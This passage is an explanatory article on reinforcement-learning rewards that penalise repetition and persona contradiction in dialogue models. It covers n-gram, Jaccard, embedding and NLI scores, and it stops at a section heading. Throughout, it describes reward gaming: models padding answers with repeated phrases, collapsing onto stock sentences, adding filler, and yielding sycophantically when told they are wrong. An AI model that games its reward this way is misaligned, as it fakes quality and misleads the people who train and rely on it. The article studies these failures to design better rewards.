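# Rewards against repetition and inconsistency in dialogue, and how models game them

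## Why dialogue models repeat and contradict themselves, and what a reward can change

A dialogue model is a language model that writes one side of a conversation. For as long as researchers have trained such models on human text, the models have repeated what the conversation already contains and contradicted what the speaker has said or who the speaker is. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a program gives each reply a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. To discourage both repetition and contradiction, a designer can lower the reward whenever a reply shows either. However, a model can often raise its score without conversing any better.

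*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes transcripts that show both faults. In them, pairs of language models chat, and each model has a persona, a short set of facts about the speaker that its replies must respect. One model plays Deborah, who has lived in West Virginia all her life. Her partner, Emilia, mentions finding "solace in the vibrant beauty of the Duluth area's parks and trails". Deborah's next turn repeats Emilia's whole sentence word for word. The two then repeat it to each other for two more rounds with small changes.

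In another conversation, a model plays Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery there. The model answers a friendly opening question by saying that he is "originally from the Pacific Northwest" and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The next turns add details to this invented career, including a solo rescue down a cliff.

### What training on human text leaves undone

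A language model first learns by predicting the next word of human text. At each position, training lowers the loss $-\log p(w)$, where $w$ is the word the human writer used and $p(w)$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss depends only on $p(w)$, so probability given to a contradiction raises it no more than the same probability given to any other word, even a harmless synonym. Suppose a speaker has said that she is a lawyer, and the human text later uses the word "lawyer" again. A model that gives 0.6 to "lawyer", 0.3 to "attorney" and 0.1 to "doctor" has a loss of 0.51. If the last two probabilities were swapped, the loss would still be 0.51, though the model would contradict the speaker three times as often.

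Models pick up a good deal of consistency this way, because human speakers are mostly consistent. But Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, cite an early neural model that said it was a lawyer and then, one question later, a doctor. They point out that such errors are semantically plausible. "Doctor" is a likely answer to a question about jobs, so a model that has learned only what is plausible will keep making these errors.

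Researchers call the second gap exposure bias. During training, the model always continues text that a human wrote, but in use it continues text that includes its own earlier lines and any mistakes in them. Ethan's cliff rescue, for example, is a sensible continuation of a bad line.

Repetition has a more direct cause, which is that probable sentences recur. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) built a system that asks people to donate to a charity. They observed that models trained only on prediction tend to repeat the most common sentences in their training conversations, usually word for word. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), each repeat makes another more likely, and the increase is larger for sentences that were probable to begin with. A system that always picks the most probable next word then cannot escape the loop of repetition.

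A very small amount of bad data can produce this build-up. In a synthetic graph task, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) mixed looping examples into the training data at a rate of one in a thousand. As the trained model looped, its probability of repeating the loop rose towards 1.

Researchers still disagree about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two camps. One blames the training text, citing evidence that models trained on more repetitive text repeat more, while the other blames copying circuits that form inside the network during training. The two causes may be connected, since repeated training data damages some of those circuits, and nobody in the first camp has measured how much a network's design and size contribute. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews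 a further suggestion, that models, especially small ones, fall back on repetition when they are uncertain. Designers can use a reward without settling the dispute, because it acts on the model's output.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports the hypothesis that models lose their persona because the prompt that sets it comes at the start and has less influence as the conversation gets longer. The paper also suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, makes this loss worse. Sycophancy comes partly from earlier rewards for agreeable replies, so a reward can cause inconsistency as well as fix it.

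### How far current models still show the faults

Repetition occurs at three ranges. The shortest is within one reply, where a model loops on a phrase. This includes looping by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

Models can also repeat themselves across turns, as with Deborah and Emilia, but text models now rarely do this in ordinary chats. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured repetitiveness scores of only 0.02 to 0.11 for three models in multi-turn conversations. One technique for steering a model towards chosen values raised a Qwen model's score to 0.74, in conditions where its replies were also losing coherence.

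Repetition is worse outside ordinary chat. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found that seven of nine speech models eventually repeated themselves in long tests, though the result is tentative because each model was run only once. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that smaller models repeated their arguments within six turns of a persuasive dialogue.

Two models left to talk to each other are especially prone to repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), which capped replies at 50 tokens, many such conversations became repetitive and stayed that way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted through philosophy and mutual gratitude to an end state with a tiny vocabulary. In Ko and Geiping's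 own 20-turn debates, each model talking to itself settled into a characteristic range of style and content. This is milder than verbatim repetition, but it comes from the same kind of feedback. These tendencies matter for training because many methods generate practice conversations by letting two models talk.

At the longest range, models repeat themselves across separate conversations, giving every user who asks much the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated answers set too low a baseline. They find that 20% to 32% of pairs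 of answers to the same prompt exceed 0.8 even when the two answers express different ideas.

The objection makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs still pass the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers involved a river. This kind of repetition is visible only across conversations, so a reward computed from one conversation at a time cannot penalise it.

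Inconsistency also comes in three kinds. A reply can conflict with the speaker's persona, the speaker's own earlier statements, or what the user said. Welleck and colleagues define the first two broadly, to include any pair of statements that the same person would be unlikely to make. They therefore count looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events as a contradiction, although both could logically be true. An example of only the third kind is a system saying "Thanks for your donation" to a user who has just declined to donate.

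Conflict with the persona remains common in long conversations. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, ran seven models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any real one, and the models gradually slipped from their personas back into their default manner. A model playing the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt ended up describing itself as a helpful AI assistant. The dialogues fitted inside every model's context window, so truncation does not explain the loss. Larger models kept more of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount. Drift also depends on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used models' internal activations to track drift in the opposite direction, away from the default assistant character, and found only a little in coding and writing conversations but a lot in therapy-like and philosophical ones.

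Models vary widely in how readily they contradict their earlier statements. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this by replying "You are wrong!" to models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, GPT-5.2 from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 166. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found a related weakness in 17 models on clinical questions. Spreading the possible answers over several turns cut accuracy, and resistance to wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes models that contradict themselves within a single reply, stating an answer first and then reaching a different one in the explanation, usually without acknowledging it.

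Abdulhai and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 and Claude models were less than 10% accurate at keeping track of users' stated preferences in ten-turn conversations.

A model can be more consistent in one of these ways than in another. In open-ended chat, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.62 for agreement with its persona and 0.99 for agreement with its own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that in longer conversations, agreement with earlier lines rose while agreement with the persona fell. They guess that inconsistent lines are generally consistent with each other. Ethan's replies fit this pattern, since they agree with each other after the first false one.

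### One update, with four replies

In reinforcement learning, the dialogue model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The policy generates a reply or a whole conversation (a rollout). A program, another language model, or a model trained on human choices between replies then gives it a score, called the reward. Training makes replies with rewards above the average for their context more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the difference.

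This example uses the reward values of Shi and colleagues. A reply earns −2 if a detector, a program that checks replies, labels it repetitive or inconsistent. An acceptable reply earns 2, or 3 if it also uses a persuasion strategy. The example leaves out the reward of 10 for the reply that a human actually gave. Suppose the user has just refused to donate and the policy can choose among four replies, each with probability 0.25. If two replies earn −2, one earns 2 and one earns 3, the average reward is 0.25.

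| Reply | Label | Reward | Reward minus average | Probability after one update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Even a small gift can feed a child." | acceptable, persuasive | 3 | +2.75 | 0.43 |
| "That's all right. Do you have children?" | acceptable | 2 | +1.75 | 0.33 |
| "Have you heard of Save the Children?" (for the second time) | repetitive | −2 | −2.25 | 0.12 |
| "Thanks for your donation." | inconsistent | −2 | −2.25 | 0.12 |

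The last column comes from one gradient step of size 1 on the scores that the policy turns into probabilities. A real policy spreads its probability over a vast number of replies and takes much smaller steps. Still, the example shows two things that next-word prediction lacks. The contradiction now earns a lower reward than a dull but harmless reply, and the policy learns from its own mistakes instead of from human text alone. If all four replies had been repetitive, however, each would have earned the average reward of −2, and the policy would not have changed.

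Left to run, this process would put all the probability on the first reply, since 3 is the highest reward on offer. Every user who refused would then hear the same sentence, so a reward against repetition within a conversation would have produced repetition across conversations. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the model it started from. In its common form, training maximises

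$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward of reply $y$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the policy's own replies. With $\beta = 1$, training on the four replies settles at about 0.72 for the first and 0.27 for the second, with half a percent for each of the two bad ones.

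Shi and colleagues added their penalty mainly to preserve fluency, but it worked only for a while, and the policy kept drifting as training went on. Its fit to held-out human conversations improved at first and then worsened, so they trained only briefly and found the best fit at the seventh of 35 passes. The penalty also doesn't target repetition or contradiction. If the starting model repeats itself, the penalty pulls the policy back towards repeating.

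Even so, rewards can raise the scores substantially. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward for agreeing with its persona, as scored by a larger language model. The agreement score rose by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 20.6% when the model played a student, and 37.6% when it played a therapy patient. Training directly rewarded this score, so it matters that human raters also saw an improvement.

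### When the score and the goal come apart

The intended property is what the designer wants, such as a conversation that does not contradict itself. The reward is a number used as a proxy for that property. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without improving the intended property, or while harming it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

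Shi and colleagues first tried rewarding replies that a classifier identified as persuasive. The classifier agreed with a human expert 79.4% of the time, but it tended to favour common sentences. The policy ended up producing common sentences all the time, so the reward brought back the habit the project set out to remove. They replaced it with a reward for replies that passed the detectors.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions, one for the score and one for the true goal, are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers the other's. If the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, every pair is hackable unless both functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

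That theorem shows that a bad change exists, but not whether training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to practice: the score tracks the true goal on the starting model's behaviour, but optimising the score produces a model that does worse on the true goal than the starting model did. This test is a little too narrow for dialogue, because it misses cases where a policy earns the full reward for consistency but its conversations stay as inconsistent as before.

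## Scoring repetition

Every repetition score compares a piece of text with other text, which can range from the previous word to thousands of other conversations. Depending on the score, a match may mean the same characters, the same words or roughly the same meaning. Whatever the designer chooses, the score misses some repetition and lowers the reward for some good replies.

### Loops on a word or short phrase

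The shortest comparison goes one word back. For a reply with words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the share of immediately repeated words is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb{1}[w_t = w_{t-1}],$$

where the indicator is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. "I I I like dogs" has four adjacent pairs and two matches, so it scores 0.5. The measure wrongly penalises "very, very good" and the grammatical "had had". It also misses any loop longer than a word: "I like dogs I like dogs" scores zero.

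Training recipes therefore penalise a wider range of patterns. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish, penalises phrases of one to five tokens (words or pieces of words) that repeat back to back, any token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and any run of four or more identical characters. It divides the total by the square root of the text's length in tokens and caps the result at 1, so a total of 10 becomes 1 in a 100-token text but 0.1 in a 10,000-token one. The resulting penalty has a weight of 0.3 in the reward.

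These limits suit long reasoning better than chat. In a six-word answer, each word makes up 17% of the text, which is over the 15% limit. The character rule would also flag the number 10000.

*Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), a recipe for models that answer spatial questions about images, uses a blunter rule. It subtracts 3 from the reward if a character repeats at least 50 times or a word at least 20 times, while a well-formed response earns only 1. The rule makes sense only if it counts consecutive repeats, since a long answer normally contains "the" at least 20 times, so it catches severe breakdowns but misses milder repetition.

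A score also has no effect on loops that never appear in the rollouts. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a model that transcribes documents, tended to loop when it always picked the most probable next token. In rollouts it picked tokens partly at random, and fewer responses ran on to the length limit as the temperature, which controls the randomness, rose. In early runs at a temperature of 1.0, such responses were rare and the looping did not decrease, though other settings also differed between those runs. The developers chose 0.8, which kept some of the failures in the training samples.

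### Phrases that come back within a reply

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The share of repeated n-grams in a text is

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}.$$

"We should check the dose and we should check the dose" has nine 3-grams, of which six are distinct, so a third are repeats. The one-word measure gives zero because no word immediately follows itself.

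With $n = 1$, the fraction in this formula is the share of different words. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) adds that share to the reward, along with up to 1 point for length, with the full point given at 50 words, and 0.3 for punctuation. Word order makes no difference, so any 50 different words with a full stop would get the maximum reward. Longer texts score lower on diversity because common words recur. An explanation of 200 words, 110 of them different, gets 0.55 for diversity, while one of 50 words, 40 of them different, gets 0.8, even if neither repeats a point.

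Longer n-grams come closer to what a reader would call repetition. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) describes a medical reasoning model that needed a penalty of this kind because its reward also depended on length. A correct answer earned more if it was short, and a wrong answer earned more if it was long, which was meant to encourage further work on hard questions. The model began repeating phrases to lengthen its answers.

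Adly and colleagues responded with a 3-gram penalty. It splits the text into words and compares the number of different three-word sequences (3-grams) with the total. Once repetition passes a threshold, it subtracts from the reward, and it subtracts more as repetition increases. They do not publish the threshold or the size of the penalty. Training still became unstable around step 526, when the model started adding meaningless filler and putting double asterisks around nearly every word. The repetition score dipped sharply, but the model later recovered.

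The length reward and the penalty both come from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's main setting, a wrong answer scored −10 if it was very short, and the score rose to 0 as the answer approached the length limit. A correct answer scored between 1 and 2. A model that could not solve a problem could therefore gain nearly 10 points by writing more, and repeating itself was an easy way to do so. The incentive to pad was strongest when accuracy was low.

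Yeo and colleagues look for repeated runs of 40 tokens and subtract 0.05 at every token of a repeat, leaving the first copy unpenalised. Repeating a 45-token passage once brings a total penalty of 2.25, but a 39-token passage is too short to be penalised. They found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than giving the whole answer one score, presumably because it marked where the fault was. With the penalty, the model wrote shorter answers and did better on test problems.

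Only some models need such a penalty. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trains models to adjust the length of their medical reasoning. Without an n-gram penalty, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters filled its whole budget of 1,024 tokens with loops, and its average accuracy was 13.26%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.59% and it used 64 tokens on average. Qwen models trained with the same method did not need the penalty.

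Adly and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues use very different values of $n$, and each choice has a drawback. A 3-gram measure, for example, counts stock phrases like "the patient has" as repeats. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) addresses this problem in a related task, detecting when a model's reasoning copies out its answer in advance. It treats a shared 4-gram as strong evidence of copying, but counts a shared 3-gram only if the two texts also overlap substantially.

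A 40-token window almost never penalizes a harmless phrase, but it is too long for most conversation. Utterances in the donation conversations that Shi and colleagues used average 19 tokens, so a system could repeat a typical one in full without penalty.

No value of $n$ separates bad repetition from text that repeats by design, such as tables, lists and song lyrics. *Typhoon OCR 2* tested a decoding setting that makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. The setting reduced looping, but the developers warn that it can also discourage a correct transcription when several table cells contain the same digit. A reward that counts repeated n-grams carries the same risk.

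### A reply against earlier turns

When Deborah repeats Emilia's sentence, her reply passes all the scores above, because it contains no repetition when read alone. To catch it, a scorer has to compare the reply with the conversation so far. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in two sentences, it is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either:

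$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Shi and colleagues built their repetition detector on this measure. For each candidate reply, the detector works as follows:

1. It normalises the text and computes the Jaccard similarity between the candidate and each sentence of the conversation so far.
2. If every similarity is below 0.5, the candidate passes.
3. Otherwise, a classifier labels the candidate as a question or a statement.
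4. A question counts as repetition only if the user has already answered it.
5. A statement counts as repetition unless it answers what the user has just asked.

Suppose a speaker has said "I love to cook for my two dogs". If the next reply is "I love to cook for my dogs", the two sentences share seven of their eight different words, so the score is 0.88, well over the limit. "Making meals for the pair of hounds is a joy" gives the same information but shares only the word "for" with the original. Together, those two sentences contain 17 different words, so the score is 1/17, or 0.06, and the paraphrase passes.

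Sentences with the same frame cause false alarms. "Do you have any children" and "Do you have any pets" share four of their six distinct words, for a score of 0.67, though they ask different things. The measure also ignores how each word affects the meaning. "I want to donate" and "I do not want to donate" also score 0.67, so a contradiction can look like a repeat.

Steps 3 to 5 remove some false alarms. If the user has not said whether they have pets, the detector does not flag the question. These steps also allow for necessary repetition. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks how to donate, and the system explains that the donation will come out of their task payment. When the user later asks for a reminder, the system repeats the sentence. This is the reply the user wanted, even though its similarity to the earlier one is 1.

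After all five steps, the detector labelled 9.0% of the candidates repetitive. The exemptions are limited by the system's record of the conversation, which tracks just five attributes, such as whether the user has children. Classifiers fill in that record, with F1 scores of 0.66 on the system's turns and 0.62 on the user's. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is best. If a classifier misses the user's answer, the system can ask the same question again without penalty.

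### Newer versions of the overlap score

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) applies a stricter rule to game characters. It splits each reply into sentences, drops those under five written characters, and compares the rest with every sentence in the game character's earlier replies. It again uses Jaccard similarity, but over pairs of adjacent written characters instead of words, which suits Chinese because it has no spaces between words. If any two sentences score above 0.4, the reply earns 0. Otherwise it earns 1, provided it also meets the format and length rules.

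Splitting the reply into sentences catches repetition that comparing whole replies can miss. If a seven-word sentence is repeated inside a reply with 20 different words, the similarity between the old sentence and the whole reply is only 7/20, or 0.35. Compared sentence by sentence, it is 1. But the number of comparisons grows with the conversation. A three-sentence reply that follows 24 others of the same length involves 216 comparisons, and one chance match is enough to lose the reward. The rule has no exception for necessary repetition, so a character who repeats directions at a player's request would earn nothing. Sentences under five characters can be repeated without penalty, which allows short greetings but also short catchphrases.

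Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, train a model for negotiations and similar social tasks. They multiply its reward by 1 minus the ROUGE-2 F1 score between its reply and its previous one. That score is twice the number of adjacent word pairs the two replies share, divided by the total number of such pairs in both. The penalty has no threshold and grows with the overlap, so an exact repeat earns no reward, however well it serves the negotiation.

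The table gives the earlier examples' scores on all three measures. The character-pair figures are only illustrative, because a Chinese character carries much more information than a letter.

| Sentences compared | Word Jaccard (Shi and colleagues flag 0.5 or more) | Character-pair Jaccard (Kuaishou GameMind Lab flags more than 0.4) | ROUGE-2 F1 (Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 minus this) |
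| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I love to cook for my two dogs" / "I love to cook for my dogs" | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| "I love to cook for my two dogs" / "Making meals for the pair of hounds is a joy" | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| "Do you have any children" / "Do you have any pets" | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Changing the unit of comparison makes little difference here. All three measures catch the near copy, miss the paraphrase and penalise the new question.

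*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also uses no threshold. Its system sells motor insurance, and the reward includes 1 minus the word Jaccard similarity with the previous reply, at a weight of 0.15. This reward trains a component that chooses which expert modules to consult before another model writes the reply. Without a threshold, even ordinary shared words such as "your" and "policy" lower the reward slightly. Both this score and Wang and colleagues' compare each reply only with the previous one, so a system that alternates between two stock replies would lose almost no reward.

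There is little evidence that either term reduced repetition. When Kirti and colleagues removed theirs, the share of distinct 2-grams fell only from 0.991 to 0.989. But they computed that share within each reply and then averaged, so it could hardly reflect repetition between replies. Removing the repetition term from Wang and colleagues' system lowered the goal score from 7.63 to 7.59 out of 10 and the overall score from 3.69 to 3.53. Neither score measures repetition directly.

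A threshold can also work as an allowance. *SimPOTrans* (2026), a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, penalises only the overlap above 0.65 between one output and the next. With $M$ outputs and $o_m$ as the n-gram overlap between output $m$ and the one before it, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M}\max(0,\; o_m - 0.65).$$

Moderate overlap is free. If a speaker says the same thing twice, though, a faithful translation has to repeat it and loses reward.

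Averaging over outputs weakens the penalty. One exact copy among eleven otherwise fresh outputs adds a penalty of 0.35/10, or 0.035. *SHUSH* (2026) describes a related problem in assistants that comment on a video unprompted. If all the comments so far are equally repetitive, adding another like them does not change the average. The main reward had no penalty for a further attempt and rose if the attempt was better, so the assistant could gain by talking more. A second penalty, for comments that start with the same words, missed rephrasings. The remedy in *SHUSH* is to make the penalty depend directly on the number of comments.

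### Similar meaning in different words

To catch the hounds paraphrase, a scorer needs some measure of meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, and places sentences with similar meanings close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

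Shi and colleagues tried embeddings but went back to Jaccard similarity, which they found to be the simplest and most effective measure. They chose it because their model usually repeated itself word for word. Embeddings could well be the better choice for a model that repeats itself in different words.

*PEER* (2025), which trains a model for emotional support, uses embeddings because its replies became more repetitive late in training. It divides the reward $r$ of each reply by two factors:

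$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{(1 + \tau s_{\text{history}})(1 + \tau s_{\text{group}})}.$$

Here $s_{\text{history}}$ is the reply's average cosine similarity to the utterances in the conversation so far, and $s_{\text{group}}$ is its average similarity to the other replies the model sampled for the same prompt. The coefficient $\tau$ protects short replies such as "hello" and "goodbye". It rises with the average length of the sampled replies, from 0.18 at two words to almost 1 at 20.

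If a long reply has a similarity of 0.6 on both averages, its reward falls to $1/1.6^2$, or 39% of the original. But averaging over the history makes a single copy hard to detect. If a conversation has 20 utterances, each with a similarity of 0.3 to the new reply, the average is 0.3. If the reply instead copies one of them exactly, the average rises only to 0.335, which lowers the reward by less than 3%. Using the highest similarity, as Kuaishou GameMind Lab does, would detect the copy.

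The history also includes what the user said. A supportive listener often restates the other person's feelings, and this formula makes that expensive.

A more general weakness of embeddings is that sentences on the same topic score high even when they make different points. "I have two dogs" and "I have no dogs" are usually close together. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the 0.8 threshold because of this weakness. A low cut-off penalizes speakers for staying on topic, and a high one misses paraphrases.

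### Sameness across conversations

To catch a policy that gives every user the same reply, a scorer has to pool replies from many conversations. A common measure for this is Distinct-n:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams in all replies}}{\text{total number of n-grams in all replies}}.$$

Suppose four users each hear "Even a small gift can feed a child." The sentence has seven 2-grams, all different, so each conversation scores 1 on its own. When the four copies are pooled, only seven of the 28 2-grams are different, so the score falls to 0.25.

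Distinct-n falls as the pool grows, because common phrases recur in any large body of text. Comparisons are fair only between pools of similar size. Self-BLEU avoids some of this by scoring each reply against the others and averaging:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(y_i,\; Y \setminus \{y_i\}),$$

where $Y$ is the set of $N$ replies and BLEU measures how many of a reply's n-grams also occur in the rest. High values mean that the replies resemble each other. Both measures count wording, so they miss the same advice in different words. Averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies, as Jiang and colleagues did for each prompt, catches more of that but brings back the false alarms of embeddings.

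Verbal habits are harder to find because they may take up only a word or two of each reply. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) observed a policy that began many of its replies with "Okay". If two replies each contain 20 different words and share only this one, their Jaccard similarity is 1/39, or about 0.03, which is too low for any practical overlap threshold to flag. Counting the replies that open with "Okay" exposes the habit, but someone has to think to look for it first. The policy also tended to ask several questions at once or offer the user a set of options, and these habits have no fixed wording to count.

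Pooled scores, which measure sameness across users, can also penalize appropriate repetition. For example, everyone who asks how to donate should get the same instructions. Comparing replies to a single prompt, as *PEER* does with its group term, has the same drawback when the prompt has one right answer, but it fits easily into training because the policy already samples several replies to each prompt.

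## Scoring inconsistency

Overlap scores cannot identify contradictions, because a contradiction may share almost all its words with the earlier sentence or none of them. "I'm a vegetarian" and "That steak was delicious" share no words. Scoring inconsistency requires judging whether the same speaker could plausibly have said both things.

### Comparing sentences in pairs

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). "I have two dogs" entails "I have a pet", contradicts "I have no animals" and is neutral towards "I work in a bank".

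Welleck and colleagues reduced dialogue consistency to this task. Suppose a speaker has persona facts $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and has said $u_1, \dots, u_T$, and let $f$ be a classifier that returns one of the three labels. The speaker has contradicted herself if $f(u_i, u_j)$ is "contradiction" for some pair of her lines, and has contradicted her persona if $f(u_i, p_k)$ is "contradiction" for some line and some fact. To check a new reply, a program runs the classifier on the reply paired with each persona fact and each of the speaker's earlier lines.

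The reduction works only if every contradiction is between two sentences. Suppose a persona includes "Sam is my only brother" and "My brother is a vegan", and the reply is "Sam grilled himself a steak last night". The reply contradicts the two facts together but neither one alone, so a pairwise check misses it. Each sentence also has to make sense out of context. For example, "No, never" can't be checked without the question it answers. Because the method compares each speaker's statements only with that speaker's other statements, it also misses a system thanking a user for a donation the user has refused to make.

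### How Dialogue NLI got its labels

NLI classifiers learn from labelled pairs of sentences. The sentences in one widely used dataset were based on image captions, so Welleck and colleagues built a new dataset, Dialogue NLI, from Persona-Chat. Persona-Chat is a collection of conversations between crowdworkers who each played an assigned persona.

Crowdworkers summarised each of the 10,832 persona sentences as a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog). A program then attached triples to lines of conversation. If a speaker's persona included the dog sentence, any of their lines that contained "dog" or closely resembled the sentence received the same triple. Rules based on the triples determined the label for each pair, so people did not have to label hundreds of thousands of them.

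| Label | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | Both sentences have the same triple | Playing in chess tournaments / liking chess |
| Neutral | One sentence has no triple, the two facts occur together in a persona, or their relations are independent | Having an old car / having pets |
| Contradiction by relation | The relations are opposed | Disliking cooking / liking to cook |
| Contradiction by value | The relation is the same but the value differs | Being short / being seven feet tall |
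| Contradiction by number | A program has changed a number | Three sisters / four sisters |

The resulting dataset has 310,110 training pairs, 16,500 validation pairs and 16,500 test pairs. Three crowdworkers checked each test pair, and Welleck and colleagues kept the 12,376 pairs on which at least two agreed with the automatic label, discarding the other quarter. The crowdworkers upheld 88% of the contradictions produced by the number rule but only 67% of those produced by the value rule, which covers attributes such as professions, home towns and favourite foods. Applied literally, the value rule makes "I live in Chicago" contradict "I live in Illinois". The training pairs came from the same rules and nobody checked them, so a classifier trained on them learns some of these mistakes.

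The best classifier in the original paper was right on 88.2% of the test pairs and 92.5% of the checked ones. Training on dialogue greatly improved accuracy. One model scored 90.0% on the checked pairs after training on Dialogue NLI, but 47.0% after training on the caption-based dataset. Some of the accuracy may come from wording that gives away the label, though. A classifier given only one sentence of each pair was still right 51.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for always guessing the most common label.

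### From labels to a reward

For each persona fact $i$, a classifier gives each of the three labels a probability. The probability that a reply entails the fact is $E_i$, and the probability that it contradicts the fact is $C_i$. A persona has several facts, so a designer has to decide how to combine these probabilities.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, use only the highest value of each kind:

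$$R_{\text{max}} = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j.$$

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, average over all $n$ facts and give contradiction extra weight:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i, \qquad \beta = 2.$$

They reason that a reply may acceptably be neutral, whereas a contradiction is a serious error, so $\beta$ should be at least 1.

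Suppose the persona is "I have two dogs", "I work as a nurse", "I like jazz" and "I live in Ohio", and the reply is "I walk my two dogs before my shift at the bank". The classifier gives 0.9 for entailing the first fact, 0.8 for contradicting the second, and zero for everything else. The maximum formula gives $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, and the mean formula gives $0.9/4 - 2 \times 0.8/4 = -0.175$. A neutral reply, such as "How was your weekend?", gets 0 from both, so the maximum formula gives the contradictory reply a higher reward than the neutral one.

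| Reply | Maximum formula | Mean formula, $\beta = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral towards all four facts | 0 | 0 |
| Entails one fact (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Contradicts one fact (0.8) | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Entails one fact (0.9) and contradicts another (0.8) | 0.1 | −0.175 |
| Entails two facts (0.9 each) and contradicts a third (0.8) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last row shows that $\beta = 2$ only increases the penalty for a contradiction. If the reply also mentions putting on some jazz, it entails a second fact, and the mean formula scores it above a neutral reply too.

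The mean also depends on the length of the persona. A contradiction scored at 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.4 with four facts but only 0.16 with ten, while under the maximum formula it always lowers the reward by 0.8. This matters little in Persona-Chat, where a persona has four or five facts, but it would matter for a character with a page of biography.

Song and colleagues evaluate finished models with a rule that is lenient in the same way as their reward. It labels a reply as entailing the persona if the reply entails any persona fact, even if it contradicts another. But they use a different classifier for the evaluation, so they don't grade the policy with the detector used to train it.

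### The same classifier on a model's own replies

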